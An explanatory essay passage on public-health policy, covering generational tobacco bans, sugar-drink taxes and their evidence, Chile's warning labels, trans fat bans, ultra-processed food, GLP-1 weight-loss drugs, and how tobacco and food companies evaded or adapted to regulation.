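The Maldives was the first country to put such a ban into force, on November 1, 2025. It forbids everyone born on or after January 1, 2007, including tourists, to buy or use tobacco. The ban has been in force for only about a year, so it is too early to tell whether fewer young people are taking up smoking. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022 but repealed it before the ban began.

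The United Kingdom's version became law in April 2026, according to Partridge's *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026). From January 1, 2027, shops will not be allowed to sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated). Adults will not be allowed to buy these products for them. Unlike the Maldivian law, the British one does not make smoking itself an offense.

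The ban will change almost nothing on its first day, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 that day and shops already can't sell cigarettes to anyone younger. Nobody who can legally buy cigarettes today will lose that right. This makes the ban much easier to introduce than American Prohibition, which took alcohol away from people who were used to buying it. The ban also follows a long shift away from smoking. Only 9.8 percent of British adults smoked in 2025, according to Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10*.

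Opponents object that the law will treat two adults differently for life because one was born a day later. Supporters can reply that most smokers start young and later wish they hadn't, so the law protects people before they form a habit. That is a good argument for restricting sales to teenagers, but it weakens as the people covered grow older. By 2040 shop assistants will have to refuse some customers in their early thirties while serving others who are slightly older. The older customers can easily share a pack with younger friends, so the ban will depend heavily on whether those older friends still smoke.

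## Do sugar taxes and changing food norms work?

A tax on sugary drinks can change the recipe as well as the buyer's behavior, because a soft drink company can take out half the sugar and keep selling the drink under the same name. Cigarettes are different because nobody has found a way to make them safe. Tufts University's *South and Southeast Asia Lead the World on Taxing Sugary Drinks* (2026) announced a study of 183 countries, which found that 64 of them, with about 3.5 billion people, had adopted such taxes for health reasons between 1990 and 2024. Countries were more likely to adopt one if diabetes and obesity were common there, but not if people drank more soda, which suggests that governments were responding to poor health rather than to soda consumption.

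### Two kinds of tax

A flat tax applies the same rate to all taxed drinks, whatever their sugar content. The rate can be a fixed sum per liter or a percentage of the price. A tiered tax has higher rates for drinks with more sugar. The UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, announced in 2016 and in force since April 2018, is tiered. Its initial rates were 24 pence a liter for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters and 18 pence for those with 5 to 8 grams. Drinks with less than 5 grams are not taxed.

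Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, used to contain 10.3 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters. At the top rate, its maker would have owed 12 pence on a half-liter bottle. Cutting the sugar to 7.9 grams would have saved 3 pence, and cutting it below 5 grams would have saved all 12. Under a flat tax on sugary drinks, the maker would owe the same amount for all three recipes, so it would gain nothing by removing only some of the sugar.

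AG Barr's *Regular IRN-BRU is reducing its sugar content* announced a recipe with 4.7 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters from January 2018, three months before the levy began. The company replaced the sugar with sweeteners, including aspartame. The Independent's *Irn-Bru has popular recipe replaced with low-sugar alternative* reported that more than 42,000 people had signed a petition against the change. Anyone who kept buying the half-liter bottle got 23.5 grams of sugar instead of 51.5, without having to decide to cut down. The Grocer also reported that AG Barr planned to get more than 90 percent of its own drinks below 5 grams per 100 milliliters.

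The weakness of tiers is that a company has no tax reason to keep cutting sugar once its drink is just under the threshold. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, found that drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters made up 2 percent of the liters sold before the levy and 10 percent afterwards. In January 2028 the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams, so the maker of a drink with 4.7 grams will owe the tax unless it changes the recipe again.

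### Mexico, Berkeley and Philadelphia

Mexico introduced a flat tax of one peso a liter on sugary drinks in January 2014, which raised prices by roughly 10 percent. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues used the shopping records of about 6,000 urban households to project what people would have bought if earlier trends had continued. Purchases of taxed drinks were 6 percent below that projection on average in 2014 and 12 percent below it by December. The poorest households cut back most. In 2015 the average gap widened to almost 10 percent. However, the tax applied nationwide, so the researchers had no untaxed Mexicans to compare with, and Mexico began taxing high-calorie snacks at the same time.

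Berkeley, California, was the first American city to pass a soda tax for health reasons. It has charged distributors one cent an ounce since March 2015. Lynn Silver and colleagues studied checkout data from two supermarket chains and found that sales of taxed drinks fell by 9.6 percent in Berkeley in the first year, while they rose by 6.9 percent in the chains' stores in nearby cities. Bottled water sales in Berkeley rose. Some of the rise in taxed drinks elsewhere could be Berkeley residents shopping across the city line, which would make the tax look more effective than it was. In a separate survey of low-income neighborhoods, people reported drinking 21 percent less soda and other sugary drinks than before the tax, while people in Oakland and San Francisco reported drinking slightly more. But Berkeley is a small, well-educated city whose voters had just approved the tax after a loud campaign,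 and the campaign may have put people off soda.

Philadelphia is a harder test because it is large and much poorer. Since January 2017 it has taxed sweetened drinks, including diet ones, at 1.5 cents an ounce. Christina Roberto and colleagues compared large chain stores there with similar stores in Baltimore. Sales of taxed drinks in Philadelphia fell by 51 percent, but higher sales in the Pennsylvania towns just outside the city offset about a quarter of the decline, leaving a net fall of about 38 percent. A later analysis by Stephan Seiler and colleagues found that shopping outside the city offset more than half of the decline, leaving a net fall of 22 percent. Either figure is a large response, and a national tax mostly avoids the problem of people crossing a city line to buy untaxed drinks.

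Including diet drinks also made Philadelphia's tax less effective at reducing sugar consumption, because buyers couldn't avoid the tax by switching from regular to diet cola. The city wanted to fund preschools, and a broader tax raises more money.

In *Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (2022), Andreyeva, Marple and colleagues combined results from 62 studies worldwide. On average, sellers passed on 82 percent of the tax and sales fell by 15 percent. The price elasticity was −1.59, so buyers of sugary drinks respond far more strongly to price than smokers do. Inflation weakens taxes set at a fixed amount, as it did with alcohol taxes in the United States. In *Estimating the cost of not setting the Health Promotion Levy at 20%* (2026), Dare, Thsehla and colleagues calculate that inflation has reduced South Africa's levy from about 11 percent of the price to 8 percent.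 Earlier WHO guidance, cited in *Fiscal Policy for Health*, suggested a tax large enough to raise prices by at least 20 percent.

### How much sugar did the British levy remove?

British companies changed their recipes faster than the Treasury expected. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), about 65 percent of the drinks that had contained more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters were below that level by 2019. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half the original forecast of £520 million, because so few drinks were still subject to it. The total sugar sold in soft drinks fell 35 percent, from 135,500 tons in 2015 to 87,600 in 2019, according to official figures quoted in *Potential effects of sugar-sweetened beverage taxation on oral and systemic health outcomes*.

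Sugar in soft drinks was falling in other countries too. *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe* (Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared four countries with tiered taxes to a weighted mix of eight without a soft drink tax. It measured the average sugar content of all soft drinks sold, counting popular drinks more heavily. By 2022, British drinks had 1.7 grams less sugar per 100 milliliters than predicted from the comparison, and the true figure is probably between 0.8 and 2.6. The paper estimated smaller reductions in France and Portugal and a small increase in Ireland, but all three estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

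The British rates were higher than those in the other three countries, which may be why the British tax did more. The UK is also a large market, so a new recipe pays for itself sooner there. The Irish result is disputed. *Ireland's sugar tax on soft drinks worked* (Walsh, 2026) argues that the tax was effective and that higher rates would persuade manufacturers to cut sugar further. In Poland, which introduced its tax in 2021, the sugar in carbonated drinks fell from 8.6 to 6.9 grams per 100 milliliters, according to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*. That is a before-and-after comparison, without untaxed countries to show what would have happened anyway.

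Estimates of how much the levy reduced British sugar purchases differ by a factor of about nine. The IFS cites a 2025 study that found a fall of 18 kilocalories per person per day, nearly 80 percent of it from new recipes and the rest from people switching drinks. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) used the scanned purchases of about 22,000 households, with toiletries as a control for general shopping trends. A year after the levy began, households were buying 2.6 percent more soft drinks by volume than the earlier trend predicted, but 2.7 percent less sugar in those drinks, a reduction of 8 grams per household per week. For an average household of 2.4 people, that is about 2 kilocalories per person per day.

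The choice of counterfactual probably explains much of the gap. In Rogers and colleagues' data, the sugar that households bought in soft drinks fell by 16 percent, from 364 grams per week before the announcement to 307 afterwards. But purchases of sugary drinks had been declining for years, and the researchers assumed that the decline would have continued at the same pace without the levy. If it would have slowed, the levy's effect was larger than the estimated 2.7 percent. The paper replaces a 2021 version that reported a fall of about 10 percent. The researchers withdrew that version after they found a mistake in how they had weighted the data.

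The levy clearly made British soft drinks less sugary, but how much sugar it removed from people's diets is much less certain. Rogers and colleagues did not find that people bought more confectionery or alcohol instead, which had been one of the main worries.

The changes planned for 2028 will do little by comparison. The government will lower the threshold and end the exemption for sweetened milk drinks, which the IFS expects to cut intake by 0.3 kilocalories per person per day. Companies can stay under the lower threshold by removing half a gram of sugar, and their customers then won't face a price rise that might have moved them to diet drinks. Drinks with over 8 grams will become relatively cheaper. Raising the top rate by 7 pence a liter would have the same average effect but cut sugar more among the households that consume the most.

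The levy has not ruined the industry. *UK soft drinks sector saw inflation-busting ‘record’ year in 2025* (West, 2026) reports record sales by value. Other governments still find the model attractive. In October 2026, the German government approved a draft tax with tiered rates that would begin in 2028, according to *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks* (Henry, 2026).

### Teeth and weight

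Sugar feeds the bacteria that cause tooth decay, so a sugar tax should benefit teeth fairly directly. Rogers, Conway and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy*, counted English children admitted to hospital to have decayed teeth removed. By February 2020, admissions were 12 percent lower than expected from the trend before the levy was announced, which would mean about 5,600 fewer a year.

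Admissions fell by 29 percent among children under five and by 5.5 percent among those aged five to nine, but oddly did not change among older children, who get a larger share of their sugar from soft drinks. Young children's teeth may respond faster. But admissions were already falling, and the study had no control group. The researchers also found no overall change when they measured from the start of the levy instead of its announcement, possibly because makers had already changed many recipes by then.

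Evidence from other countries is sparse. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy on ethnic inequalities* (Salomon-Ibarra, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one study from Mexico that found less tooth decay after the tax there and one from the United States that found no overall effect. Its own analysis, which runs to the end of 2024, found that the UK levy did not narrow ethnic gaps in tooth extractions.

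The evidence on weight is weaker still. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, used measurements of about a million children a year. In November 2019 obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points below the projected trend, and the difference was largest in the poorest areas. There was no such difference among boys of the same age, who drink more sugary drinks than girls do, or among children aged four and five. Obesity among the older girls still rose slightly during the study, from an average of 17.3 percent to 17.9, so the benefit exists only in comparison with a steeper projected rise. It could be real, but nobody has yet convincingly explained why it would appear in girls and not boys.

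Any effect on weight would probably be hard to detect. Kevin Hall, a physiologist then at the US National Institutes of Health, and his colleagues calculated that an adult who permanently eats 24 kilocalories a day less will eventually weigh about one kilogram less. At that rate, the larger estimate for the British levy, 18 kilocalories a day, would mean a drop of about 750 grams over several years, and the smaller estimate, 2 kilocalories, a drop of about 80 grams. Many other influences on national weight are larger than that. In the 2024–25 school year, 10.5 percent of English four- and five-year-olds were obese, the highest share since measurements began in 2006, apart from the pandemic peak.

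Two reviews from September 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* reports that the effect on childhood obesity varies by place and treats the British study as the most direct evidence available. *Breaking the obesity-cancer link* describes the levy's effect on obesity in the population as limited and debated. There is hardly any evidence on health in poorer countries. *Effectiveness of sugar taxation policies in Asia and Africa* found only seven suitable studies, just one of which looked at outcomes such as obesity. Sugar taxes reliably reduce purchases of sugary drinks and can reduce sugar if their tiers are well designed. They may well help children's teeth, but nobody has shown that they reverse obesity.

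### Warning labels in Chile

Chile went beyond taxes. Since June 2016, packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories have had to carry black octagonal warnings on the front, one for each limit exceeded. Companies may not advertise these foods to children under 14, and schools may not sell them. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and again in 2019.

Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues followed the purchases of about 2,400 Chilean households. In the first year and a half of the policy, people bought 24 percent less of the drinks that had to carry a warning than expected from earlier trends. Calories and sugar from all packaged food and drink fell less, by about 3.5 percent and 10 percent, because people partly replaced the labeled products with others. As in Mexico, the policy took effect across the whole country at once, so the study compares actual purchases with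 a projection.

The labels gave companies a reason to change their recipes, much as the tiers of the British levy did. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products exceeding at least one limit fell from 51 to 44 percent within about a year. Preschool children also saw far fewer television advertisements for these foods. Because the labels, advertising limits and school rules all began together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the combination makes sense as a way to change a norm, since children get the same message at home, in the shop and at school, which won't sell foods with the black octagon.

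Where a shop displays a product can matter too, and Berkeley now bans unhealthy food and drink from checkout displays. Mercer (2026), in *Berkeley’s healthy checkout rule linked to lower soda sales, study finds*, describes a study in which soda sales fell by an estimated 39.5 percent relative to comparison cities once Berkeley could enforce the rule. That estimate is very uncertain, and candy sales did not fall similarly.

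### Trans fat

The removal of industrial trans fat is probably the clearest success in food policy, and it required almost no effort from consumers. Manufacturers made this fat by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which solidified the oil and kept it from going rancid. Margarine, pastry and frying oil often contained it for most of the twentieth century. From around 1990, studies showed that it raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind, and that people who ate more of it had more heart attacks.

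Denmark limited industrial trans fat to 2 percent of the fat in any food in 2003. New York City restricted it in restaurants a few years later. Researchers who collected lunch receipts at the city's fast-food chains found that the trans fat in an average meal fell from 2.9 grams to 0.5. Saturated fat rose by about half a gram, so restaurants had mostly not replaced the trans fat with another harmful fat. Eric Brandt and colleagues compared New York State counties with and without restrictions. Three or more years after the restrictions began, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes in the counties that had them were about 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The US Food and Drug Administration ended most uses of partially hydrogenated oils nationwide in 2018.

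Trans fat was easy to replace because nobody craved it, most people could not taste it, and bakers could buy other fats at a modest extra cost. A rule that replaces an ingredient works best if buyers don't notice the change. Sugar is harder to remove because customers want the sweetness, so soft drink makers needed other sweeteners to replace it.

### Have food norms changed?

Soda consumption per person in the United States peaked in the late 1990s, well before any city taxed soda. Between 2003 and 2014, the share of children who had a sugary drink on a given day fell from 80 to 61 percent, and the share of adults fell from 62 to 50 percent, according to Sara Bleich and colleagues. Bottled water overtook soda by volume in 2016. News about sugar, the spread of bottled water and new rules in schools may all have contributed to the decline.

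The decline in soda drinking looks like a real change in custom, and it supports Graham's view that customs can move before laws. But changing one habit may achieve little. Obesity among American adults rose from about 31 percent in 1999–2000 to 42 percent in 2017–2018, even though people were drinking less soda for most of that time. They still ate and drank plenty of other things that appealed to the same appetite.

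Children's food improved more at school than at home. A 2010 federal law led to stricter standards for school lunches and snacks sold in schools. Junxiu Liu and colleagues rated the food American children ate between 2003 and 2018. The share they rated as poor fell from 56 to 24 percent for school food, mostly after 2010, but only from 85 to 80 percent for restaurant food. A school can change what hundreds of children eat by changing a supply contract, whereas parents have to make the choice every day, often over their child's objections.

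Governments are also adding limits aimed at particular buyers. England will ban the sale of high-caffeine energy drinks to children under 16 from April 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Children’s health further protected with energy drinks ban* (2026). By the end of 2025, 18 US states had federal permission to stop people from using food aid to buy soda, and many of them could also exclude candy. Unlike a tax, this restriction applies only to the poor, and recipients can still buy soda with their own money.

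Public concern has shifted from sugar to ultra-processed food. In a 2025 survey by the International Food Information Council, an industry-funded group, 44 percent of Americans said they knew the term, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Their diets have changed less. According to the CDC, these foods provided 55 percent of Americans' calories between 2021 and 2023, and 62 percent of children's, both slightly lower than a few years before.

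### Is "ultra-processed" a sound category?

The Brazilian epidemiologist Carlos Monteiro and his colleagues introduced the category of ultra-processed foods in 2009 as part of the NOVA system, which sorts foods by their processing rather than their nutrients. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from extracted or modified ingredients, such as starches, protein isolates and syrups, usually with additives that home cooks rarely use. Typical examples are soft drinks, instant noodles, chicken nuggets and most sliced supermarket bread.

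The best evidence for the category of ultra-processed food comes from an experiment that Kevin Hall ran in a hospital ward. Twenty adults spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one, in random order. The meals offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 kilocalories a day more and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost the same amount. Something other than the listed nutrients therefore made people eat more. The cause may have been that the ultra-processed meals had more calories per bite of solid food and that people ate them faster, rather than the processing itself.

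A longer British trial found a smaller difference. Samuel Dicken and colleagues gave 55 adults each diet for eight weeks, and this time both diets followed official healthy-eating guidelines. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed food and 1 percent on the ultra-processed food. This supports the view that processing matters, but it also shows that an ultra-processed diet with good nutrients need not cause weight gain.

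Critics object that the category of ultra-processed food lumps together foods with very different effects. In large American studies, people who consumed more processed meat and sugary drinks had more diabetes and heart disease, but those who ate more packaged wholegrain bread or yogurt often had less. And when Véronique Braesco and colleagues asked French food and nutrition specialists to sort foods into the NOVA groups, the specialists often disagreed. Monteiro and 42 coauthors replied to such criticism in a series of papers in *The Lancet* in November 2025, arguing that what matters is the whole dietary pattern, in which industrial products displace meals.

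Irn-Bru's new recipe, with half the sugar and added aspartame, is a success for a sugar tax, but under the NOVA classification the drink was ultra-processed before the change and still is. Measures against all ultra-processed food would catch new products that get around every rule about sugar, but they would also condemn some useful food. The category works reasonably well as advice to shoppers, but a tax or a ban needs a narrower definition that an inspector can check.

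A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 defines ultra-processed food and requires the health department to identify the products "of concern" by 2028. Schools must begin to phase out those products in 2029 and stop serving them by 2035. The federal government began work on its own definition in July 2025.

Lawyers have started to use the category too, with little success so far. In 2024 a young man from Pennsylvania named Bryce Martinez sued eleven food companies, blaming their products for the type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease he had developed by age 16. A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025 because he had not shown which products had caused his illness. In December 2025 San Francisco sued ten manufacturers for public nuisance and deceptive marketing. A city does not have to prove what made a particular person ill. Nor did the American states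 that sued cigarette companies, which is why they did better than individual smokers had for decades.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

These measures all change the food, its price or its reputation, whereas drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Wegovy and Ozempic) and tirzepatide (Zepbound and Mounjaro) reduce the eater's appetite. Both drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone. They slow stomach emptying and act on brain regions that control hunger, so people feel full sooner and think about food less.

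Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide have far larger effects on weight than any food policy. In a trial of 1,961 adults who all received advice on diet and exercise, those who injected semaglutide weekly for 68 weeks lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight, compared with 2.4 percent for those given a placebo. In another trial, people on the highest dose of tirzepatide lost about 21 percent on average. Semaglutide also reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 20 percent in a trial of 17,604 people who were overweight and already had heart disease. For an adult weighing 100 kilograms, the average loss on semaglutide would be about 15 kilograms, roughly twenty times what even the optimistic estimate of the British levy implies.

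Use of GLP-1 drugs has grown very quickly. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health policy organization, 18 percent of adults said they had taken one for weight loss or a chronic condition such as diabetes, and 12 percent were taking one at the time. Sylvia Hristakeva and colleagues found that American households cut their grocery spending by about 5 percent within six months of a member starting a GLP-1 drug, with some of the largest reductions in chips and other snacks.

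Weight-loss drugs may have begun to lower the national obesity rate. Gallup found that 37.0 percent of American adults were obese in 2025, down from a peak of 39.9 percent in 2022. The decline was largest among people aged 40 to 64, who were also the most likely to use the drugs. A decline of this size is plausible, because if one adult in eight takes such a drug and a quarter of them fall below the threshold for obesity, the national rate drops by about three points. But Gallup asks people to report their own height and weight. The CDC, which measures people, found a rate of 40.3 percent between August 2021 and August 2023, not clearly different from the 41.9 percent it had found just before the pandemic. That survey was too early to show most of the drugs' effect.

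The drugs work only while people take them. A year after the semaglutide trial ended, participants had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues examined the records of about 125,000 American patients and found that 65 percent of those without diabetes had stopped taking the drugs within a year. Side effects are one reason. In the semaglutide trial, 44 percent of patients on the drug had nausea, compared with 17 percent on placebo, though only about one in twenty stopped taking it because of stomach problems. Patients also lose some muscle.

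Cost is probably a bigger obstacle. Wegovy had a list price of about $1,350 a month in the United States, and many insurers refused to cover it for weight loss. In November 2025 its maker, Novo Nordisk, lowered the price for patients who pay cash to $349 a month, which is still over $4,000 a year for a treatment that may be lifelong. Obesity is more common among poorer Americans, so the people who would benefit most are often the least able to pay. A sugar tax has a much smaller effect on each person, but it reaches everyone who buys soft drinks and does not require them to keep taking a drug.

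GLP-1 drugs may weaken appetites for things other than food. Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder low weekly doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

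## How have producers adapted in turn, and do the defenses last?

In 2024 Nestlé launched a line of small, high-protein frozen meals for people taking drugs such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite. Producers often respond to a defense this way. A tax, a rule or bad news changes which products are profitable, and companies look for something they can still sell profitably. When Maine banned the sale of alcohol, sellers gave away drinks with expensive pickles. British soft drink makers cut the sugar in their recipes to just below the level at which the tax applied.

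Sometimes the search produces what the government wanted, as it did with many of those recipes. It does harm when a company can satisfy the rule, or calm the public, without making the product less dangerous. Tobacco companies are the best-documented example, because lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents.

### Selling doubt

News that smoking might cause cancer gave each cigarette company a reason to advertise its brand as safer, which would have implied that other brands were dangerous. In 1953 the presidents of five companies met to plan a joint response. According to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, they agreed that none of them would compete by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others.

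On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document from the industry's archives. In it, the companies said that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were harmless. They also promised money for independent research.

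Some of the industry's own scientists already thought otherwise. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A Philip Morris executive later said the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing. A Brown & Williamson document from the late 1960s included the line "Doubt is our product". An unsettled question was enough for smokers who wanted a reason to put off quitting, so the companies did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe.

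The companies also paid for a great deal of research, but in a 1989 survey only one in six of the scientists they funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, proposed promoting the theory that smokers become ill because they differ from nonsmokers in other ways. Scientists had taken this theory seriously in the 1950s, which made it useful to the industry long after researchers had answered the question.

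In 2006, after a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, a federal judge found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years. An appeals court unanimously upheld the main findings in 2009, and the Department of Justice notes that the companies had not challenged any of the facts. But they did delay the corrections the judge had ordered them to publish. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, these ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

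These documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved. Despite the campaign, the share of Americans who told Gallup that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 92 percent in 1999. Nobody knows how much faster opinion would have changed without it, since smokers had their own reasons to disbelieve the news. Panzer thought the strategy had worked well in court and in politics but was failing with the public.

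Other industries have also funded research that cast doubt on the harms of their products. Cristin Kearns and colleagues found that in the 1960s an American sugar trade group secretly paid Harvard scientists to write a review that blamed fat for heart disease and played down the role of sugar.

### Cigarettes that only seemed safer

The 1953 agreement did not stop companies from hinting at safety. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtered cigarettes grew from 1.4 percent of American sales in 1952 to over 40 percent by the end of the decade, and that early brands made explicit health claims. Low-tar brands followed, including Marlboro Lights, which went on sale in 1971 and became the country's best-selling cigarette.

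From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured every brand's tar with a machine that took one small puff a minute. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* describes how companies then redesigned their cigarettes largely to get low readings. They made tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that each puff drew in fresh air and the machine collected less tar.

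Unlike the machine, a smoker can adjust how she smokes to get the amount of nicotine she wants, which researchers call compensation. She can take bigger puffs or more of them, or cover the holes with her lips or fingers, often without noticing. If air makes up half of each puff, a smoker who doubles the size of her puffs inhales as much tar as before, while the official figure drops by half.

The companies knew about compensation early. Cummings and colleagues quote Philip Morris's research director, who observed in 1961 that people who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more to get the same dose. According to a 1976 Brown & Williamson memo, smokers of filtered cigarettes got as much nicotine and tar as before, or more, although they had switched to protect their health.

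Between 1960 and 1990, the amount of tobacco in a Marlboro fell from 0.88 to 0.75 grams, and the particles a machine collected from its smoke fell from 27 to 16 milligrams. Some older studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered cigarettes, and Cummings and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of tobacco, rather than the filter, may explain part of that difference. But the Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had raised smokers' risk of one common type of lung cancer. Ventilated filters may have contributed because they encourage people to inhale more deeply.

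HHS, the US health department, states that millions of smokers switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting. Governments unintentionally helped to mislead them. For example, *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* reports that Australian packs carried machine-measured tar figures until 2006.

American courts found that tobacco companies had known for decades that low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce the risk. Congress banned words such as "light" and "mild" from packs starting in 2010. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, in much the same packaging. Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert found that, a year later, 92 percent of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand.

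A rule based on a test works only to the extent that the test matches what people do. Britain's sugar levy is harder to cheat than the tar test because a laboratory measures the sugar in the bottle, and how people drink it doesn't change the amount.

### Moving to other countries and other shelves

As smoking declined at home, American cigarette companies looked abroad. In the second half of the 1980s the US government threatened Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with trade sanctions unless they admitted American cigarettes, and pressed Thailand to open its market too. Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai estimated that by 1991 opening the four markets had raised cigarette consumption per person there by nearly 10 percent. Foreign brands brought modern advertising and competition to places where state monopolies had sold most of the cigarettes. Thailand lost a trade case over its import ban, but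 the ruling let it tax and restrict all cigarettes equally, so it kept its ban on advertising.

Companies have also used lawsuits to discourage strict rules in small countries. Uruguay allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, to keep companies from using color coding in place of the word "light," and required warnings on 80 percent of the pack. Philip Morris International brought an investment claim against the country in 2010, when the company's annual sales exceeded the size of Uruguay's economy. Uruguay won in 2016 with financial help from Michael Bloomberg's foundation, but a government without such help might have given in.

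About 80 percent of the world's tobacco users now live in low- and middle-income countries. Marketing by multinationals explains only part of that share, because most of those countries already had many smokers before the companies arrived.

Tobacco companies also bought food companies. R.J. Reynolds bought the children's drink Hawaiian Punch in 1963 and the biscuit maker Nabisco in 1985. Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985 and Kraft in 1988, and kept Kraft until 2007. Laura Schmidt and colleagues found documents showing that the companies applied what they had learned about flavors, colors and youth marketing to children's drinks.

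Tera Fazzino and colleagues compared foods from brands owned by tobacco companies with similar foods from other brands between 1988 and 2001. Foods from the tobacco-owned brands were 80 percent more likely to combine carbohydrates and salt at levels that make people keep eating, and 29 percent more likely to combine fat and salt at such levels. The tobacco companies may simply have bought brands that already sold such food. By 2018 the difference had disappeared because these combinations had become common across brands, which suggests that competitors could develop such foods without a tobacco company's help.

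### Nicotine without smoke

Most defenses against smoking targeted smoke or cigarettes. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into a vapor, reached the United States around 2007 and initially escaped the cigarette taxes, the advertising ban and many smoke-free laws. Juul, a device that looks like a USB stick, went on sale in 2015. In 2019, 27.5 percent of American high school students had vaped in the past month.

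Each attempt to stop youth vaping left some products uncovered. Juul withdrew its sweet flavors in late 2019, and early in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted flavored cartridges, but not disposable devices. The share of high school vapers who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020. The makers of Puff Bar, a popular disposable, then said they had switched to synthetic nicotine, because the FDA's authority covered only nicotine from tobacco. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in 2022, and some companies then switched to chemical relatives of nicotine.

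Youth vaping has nevertheless fallen a great deal. Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*, used a national survey of 23,630 students. In 2025, 7.1 percent of high school students were current vapers, about a quarter of the 2019 level. Two-thirds of the students who vaped used disposables, and 64 percent used Geek Bar, a brand the FDA had not authorized. More than a quarter of the students who vaped did so every day, so many of those who still vape are probably addicted.

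The decline may be slowing. According to *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, 5.9 percent of these students vaped in 2024. The figure for 2025 was 5.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The tobacco industry has also moved into nicotine pouches, small sachets held under the lip. Pouches produce no smoke, vapor or smell, so a teacher can easily miss them. The FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* describes student use of pouches as low and stable between 2024 and 2025, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points to a significant increase among high school students compared with 2022, an earlier starting point.

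Nine percent of adults vape and 4 percent use pouches, according to Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, a report on its July 2026 poll. Vaping is most common among people aged 18 to 29, at 17 percent. Pouch users are mostly men and, unlike smokers and vapers, tend to have higher incomes.

### The case for a safer substitute

Supporters of harm reduction see vapes and other smoke-free nicotine products as part of the solution. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the smoke causes most of the deaths, so a smoker who switches completely to a smoke-free source of nicotine avoids most of the danger. These supporters argue that treating vapes like cigarettes protects the cigarette business.

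The favorite example is Sweden, where many men use snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Rodu and Godshall (2006) argue in *Tobacco harm reduction* that snus replaced cigarettes for many of these men and gave Swedish men some of the lowest death rates from smoking in the developed world. Both are advocates, and makers of smokeless tobacco have helped fund Rodu's research, but the basic facts are not in doubt. In a 2023 European survey, 8 percent of Swedes smoked, compared with 24 percent of people across the European Union, which bans the sale of snus everywhere except Sweden.

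Skeptics reply that Sweden also had high taxes and smoke-free laws. Swedish women now smoke about as rarely as men, even though far fewer of them used snus while smoking was declining. So snus probably helped many men quit, but it can't explain all of Sweden's decline in smoking.

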